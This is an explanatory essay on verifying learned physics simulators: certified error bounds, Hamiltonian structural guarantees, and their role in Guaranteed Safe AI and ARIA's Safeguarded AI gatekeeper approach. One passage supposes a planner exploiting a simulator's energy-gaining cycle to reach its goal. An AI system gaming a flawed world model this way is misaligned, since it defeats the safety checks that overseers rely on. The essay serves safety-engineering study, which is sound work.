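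Published examples are mostly small. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) certified a Lyapunov function for an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, in about two minutes on a high-end GPU, but reports that higher dimensions remain challenging. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time systems, where the verifier must bound both the Lyapunov function and its gradient.

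All these proofs are about a model of the system. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), that model is a network trained on sampled data. A certified safe region for such a model applies to the real system only if someone has also bounded the model's error.

### Machine-checked proofs

A verifier can contain bugs or analyse an exported copy of a network that differs from the one in use. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address these problems by defining networks inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They prove that their interval bounds are valid and that automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative for the networks they support. The second result matters for Hamiltonian networks, which use automatic differentiation to compute rates of change.

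The extra assurance comes with fewer proofs and longer running times. On 30 image-classification problems, Lean's linear relaxations proved 6 safe, while an external program without Lean's checks reported 13. In another test, refining a controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean, which used an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. That model is useful because deployed networks round every result, while most verifiers assume perfect real-number arithmetic.

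George and colleagues also check a proof that the energy of a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, decreases as the network runs, though this isn't physical energy. *Dead Directions* (2026) includes a Lean proof that a training algorithm is equivariant when certain weights are rescaled. A few non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no machine-checked proof of equivariance or energy conservation for a physics network, and no certified bound for a learned Hamiltonian.

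For a learned Hamiltonian, the closest thing to a proven error bound is a test on a grid. Kemunto and colleagues compared the gradients of their pendulum network's energy with those of the true energy at 40,000 states in a square of side 2, and found an average error of 0.0003. As with sampled rotations, turning this test into a guarantee would require a proven limit on how fast the error changes between the tested points. In *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021) use statistical learning theory to bound the learned energy's error. Such bounds hold with high probability over random training data, so they don't certify a particular set of weights.

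### A certificate for the spring

Suppose a verifier has proved that the gradient of a learned energy Ĥ is within 0.01 of the true gradient at every state within 1.1 of the origin. The spring starts at q = 1, p = 0, with a true energy of 0.5. Three steps then limit the motion for all time:

1. The disc has a diameter of 2.2. By the drift bound for Hamiltonian networks, the true energy can change by at most 0.01 × 2.2 = 0.022 while the state is inside.
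2. The energy is therefore at most 0.522, and the amplitude, which is the square root of twice the energy, stays below 1.022.
3. To leave the disc, the state would need an energy of 0.605. It can never reach that energy, so it never leaves, and the first two steps always apply.

The same argument works for every starting state within 1.07 of the origin. A tool that bounds each component of the error separately, such as the one by Mathiesen and colleagues, would need a tolerance of 0.007 per component to guarantee a total error of at most 0.01.

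The certificate isn't enough without the Hamiltonian structure. In an unstructured model, the steady outward push of 0.01 from the earlier example would carry the state out of this disc in 10 units of time, or 1.6 swings.

The argument assumes that the equations of motion are solved exactly, but a time-stepping rule adds its own error. For symplectic Euler with a step of 0.1, that error is the energy oscillation of up to 0.026 found earlier. Adding it to the 0.022 from the learned energy gives a total of roughly 0.05 and an amplitude below about 1.05, still inside the disc. Leapfrog, a second-order symplectic rule, would add only about 0.001. The verifier would also have to bound higher derivatives of Ĥ to rule out fast ripples that can invalidate these estimates.

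### The right energy at the wrong time

Like the drift bounds, the certificate doesn't limit timing errors. A network that has learned Ĥ = 1.009H conserves the true energy exactly, and it meets the certificate because its gradient error is at most 0.0099 in the disc. But after about 56 cycles, the simulated mass is half a cycle ahead of the real one.

The certificate is enough if the mass only has to stay clear of a wall at q = 1.1. But a robot that has to catch the mass might need its state to within 0.1, and the network is that accurate for less than two swings. To keep the error below 0.1 for all 56 swings, the scale of Ĥ would have to be correct to within about 0.03%.

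### Where the reference comes from

A verifier can prove that Ĥ is close to H only if someone supplies H. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues doesn't require an exact formula, but it requires proven linear bounds on the true law in each box. For a spring or a spacecraft, engineers can derive these bounds from known equations.

If the law is unknown, measurements can still be used to bound the network's error, but only under further assumptions. Suppose every state in the spring's disc is within 0.002 of a measured one, the measured rates are accurate to 0.001, and the network matches them to within 0.004. Suppose also that the true rates and the network's rates each change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The network's error is then at most 0.004 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.009 everywhere in the disc. Covering the disc this densely takes about 475,000 measurements, and the number rises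 steeply with each extra state variable.

A verifier can prove a limit on how fast the network's rates change, but the limit on how fast the true rates change has to come from knowledge of the physical system. If the real spring touches a stop between two measured positions, its force changes abruptly there, and the error bound fails.

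## Whether structural constraints count as partial verification

A designer who has proved that a simulator conserves energy may want to use that result in proving that an AI system relying on the simulator is safe. Whether it can be used depends on what the safety proof requires of its world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out those requirements.

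### What Guaranteed Safe AI requires of a world model

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches that share three components. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which outcomes are acceptable. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a warehouse robot, the specification might limit speed near people, and the world model would have to predict the robot's speed for any command.

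The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also include too many possible outcomes rather than too few, because omitting one that can happen may let a dangerous system pass the check. The drawback is that a safe system may fail because of outcomes that can't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Levels 2 and 3 use models of cause and effect that people can test or fully audit. A Level 4 model has been formally verified to be a *sound abstraction* of physical law, meaning every step the real system can take has a matching step in the model. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

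A certified error bound can produce a sound abstraction, because the network plus every disturbance within the bound describes a set of motions that includes the real one. A structural guarantee alone can't do this, because it narrows the set of motions without ensuring that the real one is included. Every motion of a Hamiltonian network keeps the learned energy constant, while the real motion generally doesn't, so the model may not contain the real motion. A Hamiltonian network without an error bound therefore seems to belong at Level 1.

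Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and give a simple example of how to allow for this. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and no structural guarantee provides a value for ε.

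### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verifying a finished system from validating it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines *verification* as giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines *validation* as ensuring that the specification and the system meet the needs of users or society ("did I build the right system?"). Users of a simulator need it to match the world, so validating one means comparing it with the world.

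Under these definitions, a structural guarantee counts as verification. "The learned energy never changes" is a specification, and the proof shows that every network of that design meets it. But the proof uses no measurements of the real system, so it can't validate the simulator.

Song and colleagues list world models with formal guarantees among their research directions but note that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". They also allow for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system, which leaves room for partial verification. In 2025, they judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

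Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the framework into practice with *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In the programme's revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

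In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it changed direction because results come faster in information technology and faster AI progress makes early results more valuable. The change isn't evidence that physical world models can't work, but the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, its theory teams still aim for languages in which people can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. For scientific models, such as those of climate and weather, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Mass and energy budget checks test this kind of consistency.

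### What a structural guarantee contributes

A structural guarantee needs no test set because it covers every input, including states that a planner finds by searching and nobody has data for. It also still holds after retraining, whereas a certified bound applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. Certification can take far longer than training, as it did for Eiras and colleagues, so a developer who retrains often could rarely keep the certificate up to date.

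Ruling out a whole class of errors is especially useful when a planner searches for low-effort ways to reach a goal. If a simulated robot can gain energy by repeating a cycle of movements, the planner may find that cycle and rely on it to lift a load. In a port-Hamiltonian network, the learned energy can't grow this way because it never rises faster than the controls supply energy. Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, note that this property, *cyclo-passivity*, holds "regardless of the output" of the learned Hamiltonian. The guarantee applies to the exact equations, but Neary and Topcu solve them with RK4, which can slightly violate this limit on energy growth.

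Structural constraints can also reduce how much is left to prove. To bound the force error of a network for three atoms, a verifier might cut the range of each of the nine coordinates into 100 pieces, which gives 10¹⁸ boxes to check. If the network and the true law are both equivariant under shifts and rotations, the size of the error depends only on the three distances between the atoms. Cutting the range of each distance into 100 pieces gives at most a million boxes. If the true law lacks the rotational symmetry, for example because an electric field pushes the atoms in one direction, the verifier has to check different orientations again.

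### The untrained-network argument

A guarantee that holds for every setting of the weights also holds before training. For example, a Hamiltonian network for the spring might start with random weights that give Ĥ = q. Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = 0 and dp/dt = −1. The learned energy stays exactly constant, even though the simulated mass never moves and its momentum falls without limit.

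An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A Hamiltonian network is certain to conserve its learned energy whether or not it is accurate, so confirming that it does gives no evidence of how accurate it is. Tests can have the same weakness. For example, Shikhman's frozen simulator passed several of them by never changing anything.

Even after training, a structural guarantee is not enough to predict how well a model will conserve the true energy. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues trained on the three-body problem had the same kind of guarantee, since both computed motion from a learned energy using a symplectic integrator. In runs of 10,000 steps, the true-energy error of the model with gravity's strength factored out fell from 190% towards 89%, while the other model's energy kept drifting.

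The structural guarantee is not evidence of accuracy, but it can make other evidence of accuracy more useful. In the certified spring example, a bound on the gradient error guaranteed that the Hamiltonian model would stay inside its region forever, while an unstructured model with an equally small error could soon leave. Without the error bound, the Hamiltonian structure would not have guaranteed this.

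### Doubts about proofs for physical systems

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody should expect strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. One example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause its software to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so the proof did not cover the rest.

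A learned simulator also needs much that its structural guarantee doesn't cover. Real machines exchange energy with their surroundings, and even a port-Hamiltonian network has to learn how much energy the motors supply and friction removes. Someone has to measure the starting state, too. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Dickson argues that such facts are very hard to collect, and mentions a Google project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data from one-millionth of a human brain.

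Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, which Ammann also treats as an open problem. Even a small physical change can cause a mismatch between a simulator and the machine it models. For example, a robot arm that picks up a one-kilogram tool no longer has the inertia that the network learned.

Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He added that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another commenter objected that the steps from fundamental physics to engineering are mostly local approximations that people find with the help of experiments. On this view, someone who knew only quantum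 field theory could not work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

A further comment accuses Dickson of attacking an exaggerated version of the proposals, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens, for example, doesn't require simulating the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues had also answered the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though they may still be false.

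The dispute is narrower for software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that some proposed proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but he broadly supports using AI to write verified software. Dickson and Omohundro agree that AI can help find proofs, and AI systems have since become very good at it. Dickson objects that modelling and measurement come first and are harder.

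Conservation laws are less open to these doubts than most physical models. Conservation of energy applies directly to atoms, fluids and robots, without a chain of approximations from one scale to the next, as long as the accounting includes heat and everything else that enters or leaves. The force laws that a simulator has to learn are more open to doubt, as DFT's errors for liquid water show. But measuring the starting state and identifying the machine are just as hard when checking conservation laws as when checking anything else.

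### Two claims about a cart

An example shows which safety claims can use an energy constraint. A 2 kg cart starts at rest on a level track. Its motor can deliver at most 9 watts, and the safety argument covers the first four seconds.

The claim that the cart never exceeds 6 metres per second follows from conservation of energy, the cart's mass and the motor's rating, without a simulator. The motor supplies at most 9 × 4 = 36 joules, and friction can only take energy away. The cart's kinetic energy, ½ × 2 × v², is therefore at most 36 joules, so v is at most 6.

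Deriving the speed limit from a learned simulator could make the argument worse. Suppose a port-Hamiltonian network has learned a mass of 2.2 kg for a cart that actually weighs 2 kg. The network satisfies its own energy inequality, but with the same 36 joules it never predicts a speed above about 5.7 m/s, although the real cart can reach 6 m/s. The built-in constraint becomes useful when nobody has a formula for the energy, as with an arm full of cables and springs. The network then has to learn the energy, and a speed limit requires both the constraint and a proven bound on the error in what the network learned.

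The energy law alone can't establish the claim that, after four seconds, the cart is not on the crossing between 10 and 12 metres from its starting point. At time t the motor has supplied at most 9t joules, so the speed is at most 3√t and the distance travelled is at most 2t^1.5, which is 16 metres after four seconds. The law would rule out a crossing 20 metres away, but a simulator could obey it and place the cart anywhere within 16 metres on either side of the start. Supporting the claim requires showing that the predicted forces and timing are accurate.

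Measurement errors also affect the two claims differently. If the cart is really moving at 0.5 metres per second when the sensor reads zero, it has an extra 0.25 joules, and the speed limit rises only from 6 to 6.02 metres per second. With the same forces, the cart's position after four seconds changes by two metres, the full width of the crossing. Both claims depend on the track being level. If it drops by half a metre, gravity adds 9.8 joules and the cart can reach 6.8 metres per second.

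Knowing that energy is conserved also doesn't tell a planner which law the system follows, as the changed-law test showed.

### When components are joined

Most machines consist of several parts, and testing every combination would take too long. Neary and Topcu therefore train a port-Hamiltonian network on each part separately and join the results. The joined model's energy is the sum Ĥ₁ + Ĥ₂. Its friction matrix, control matrix and matrix J each contain the parts' matrices in separate blocks, and a matrix C that describes the connection is added to J. C has to be *skew-symmetric*, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. C then adds nothing to the rate of change of energy, because ∇Ĥ·C∇Ĥ is zero, so the inequality that held for each part also holds for the joined model.

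Whatever energy one part gains through the connection, another part loses. If a spring in the second part pulls the first part's mass with a force of 2 newtons while the mass moves towards it at 3 metres per second, the mass gains energy at a rate of 6 watts and the spring loses energy at the same rate. In tests on coupled springs with friction, Neary and Topcu accurately predicted the motion of the joined system without training on it. They also derived upper bounds on the joined model's prediction errors.

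The guarantee requires the program to solve the parts together. For example, a mass on a spring can be split between two programs, one tracking position and the other momentum. Every 0.1 units of time, they exchange their current values, and each then solves its own equation exactly, treating the other's value as fixed. The combined update is explicit Euler, and the simulation gains energy at every step because each program uses an out-of-date value from the other.

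When two certified systems are joined, their error bounds can be combined, but the result holds only while each system stays in its certified region. If the gradients of two learned energies are each within 0.01 of the true ones, the gradient of their sum is within 0.014 (0.01 × √2), so the verifier can check the parts separately. With 200 pieces per variable, checking two springs separately takes 80,000 boxes, while checking them together takes 1.6 billion. However, joining the systems can take one of them outside its certified region. In the certified spring example, a spring with energy 0.5 stays within 1.1 of the origin, where its energy is at most 0.605. If a connection lets one spring take the other's energy, it can reach an energy of 1.0 and a distance of 1.41, well outside the certified region.

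Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for certifying a system built from components. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Its certificate shows that a safe state stays safe as long as the inputs satisfy the assumption, and that every safe state produces outputs that satisfy the guarantee. Joining components also requires certifying the wiring, by showing that the components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about outside inputs, imply every component's assumption.

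The cart's speed certificate assumes a motor power of at most 9 watts. If the motor controller's certificate guarantees only that power stays below 16 watts, both certificates are correct, but the wiring check fails. The cart could then reach 8 metres per second. Capucci and Myers develop the algebra and leave practical tools for future work.

They also give a rule for transferring a certificate from one system to another. It requires a map that sends every state of the second system to a state of the certified one and preserves how the systems behave. If the certified system is a simulator and the other is a real machine, validating the simulator means establishing that map. A learned simulator's predictions are approximate, so an exact map will rarely exist, and the argument needs an error bound to cover the difference.

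### Cruxes

People who disagree about whether structural constraints count as partial verification can agree on all the mathematics, because they may mean different things by "partial". If it means proving some property of the simulator, the constraints count. If it means completing part of a safety argument, they count only when the argument uses them. The test is whether the conclusion still follows without the guarantee. For the certified spring it doesn't, so the proof needs the guarantee. The guarantee isn't needed to prove the cart's speed limit, and it isn't enough to prove the claim about the crossing.

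People can also disagree about whether the real system will obey the built-in law for the whole period the safety claim covers. An engineer may be confident of this for a satellite and much less so for a robot that people can push. They can also disagree about whether anyone can bound the error in what the network learned. The certificates of Mathiesen and colleagues for known physical laws covered up to seven state variables. If verifiers can't handle many more, a large simulator will have a structural guarantee and test results but no proof connecting them.

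### Three grades of assurance

A safety argument should state which of three grades of assurance it has for each property of its simulator.

| Grade | What someone has shown | States covered | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural guarantee | Every network of this design has the property | All | Still holds |
| Certified bound | This network stays within a known distance of a stated law | A chosen region | Needs a new proof |
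| Passed test | This network obeyed a law or matched data in the runs tried | Only those tested | Needs a new test |

The table lists the grades from widest coverage to narrowest, but a grade with wider coverage can't replace one with narrower coverage. Only a test against measurements compares the simulator with the real system. A certified bound compares it with a stated law, and a structural guarantee holds regardless of how well the network has learned. An argument that a simulator is accurate therefore needs real measurements, if only to show that the stated law describes the real system.

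Measurements can continue while the machine is running. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can monitor during use, and Ammann's plans include software that checks whether incoming observations fit the model. A conservation law makes this check easy. If sensors show the cart moving at 3.5 metres per second after one second, it has 12.25 joules of kinetic energy, although the motor could have supplied at most 9. The track may slope, someone may have pushed the cart, or the motor may be stronger than its rating. The check can't identify the cause, but it shows that the proof no longer applies, early enough for the cart to brake.
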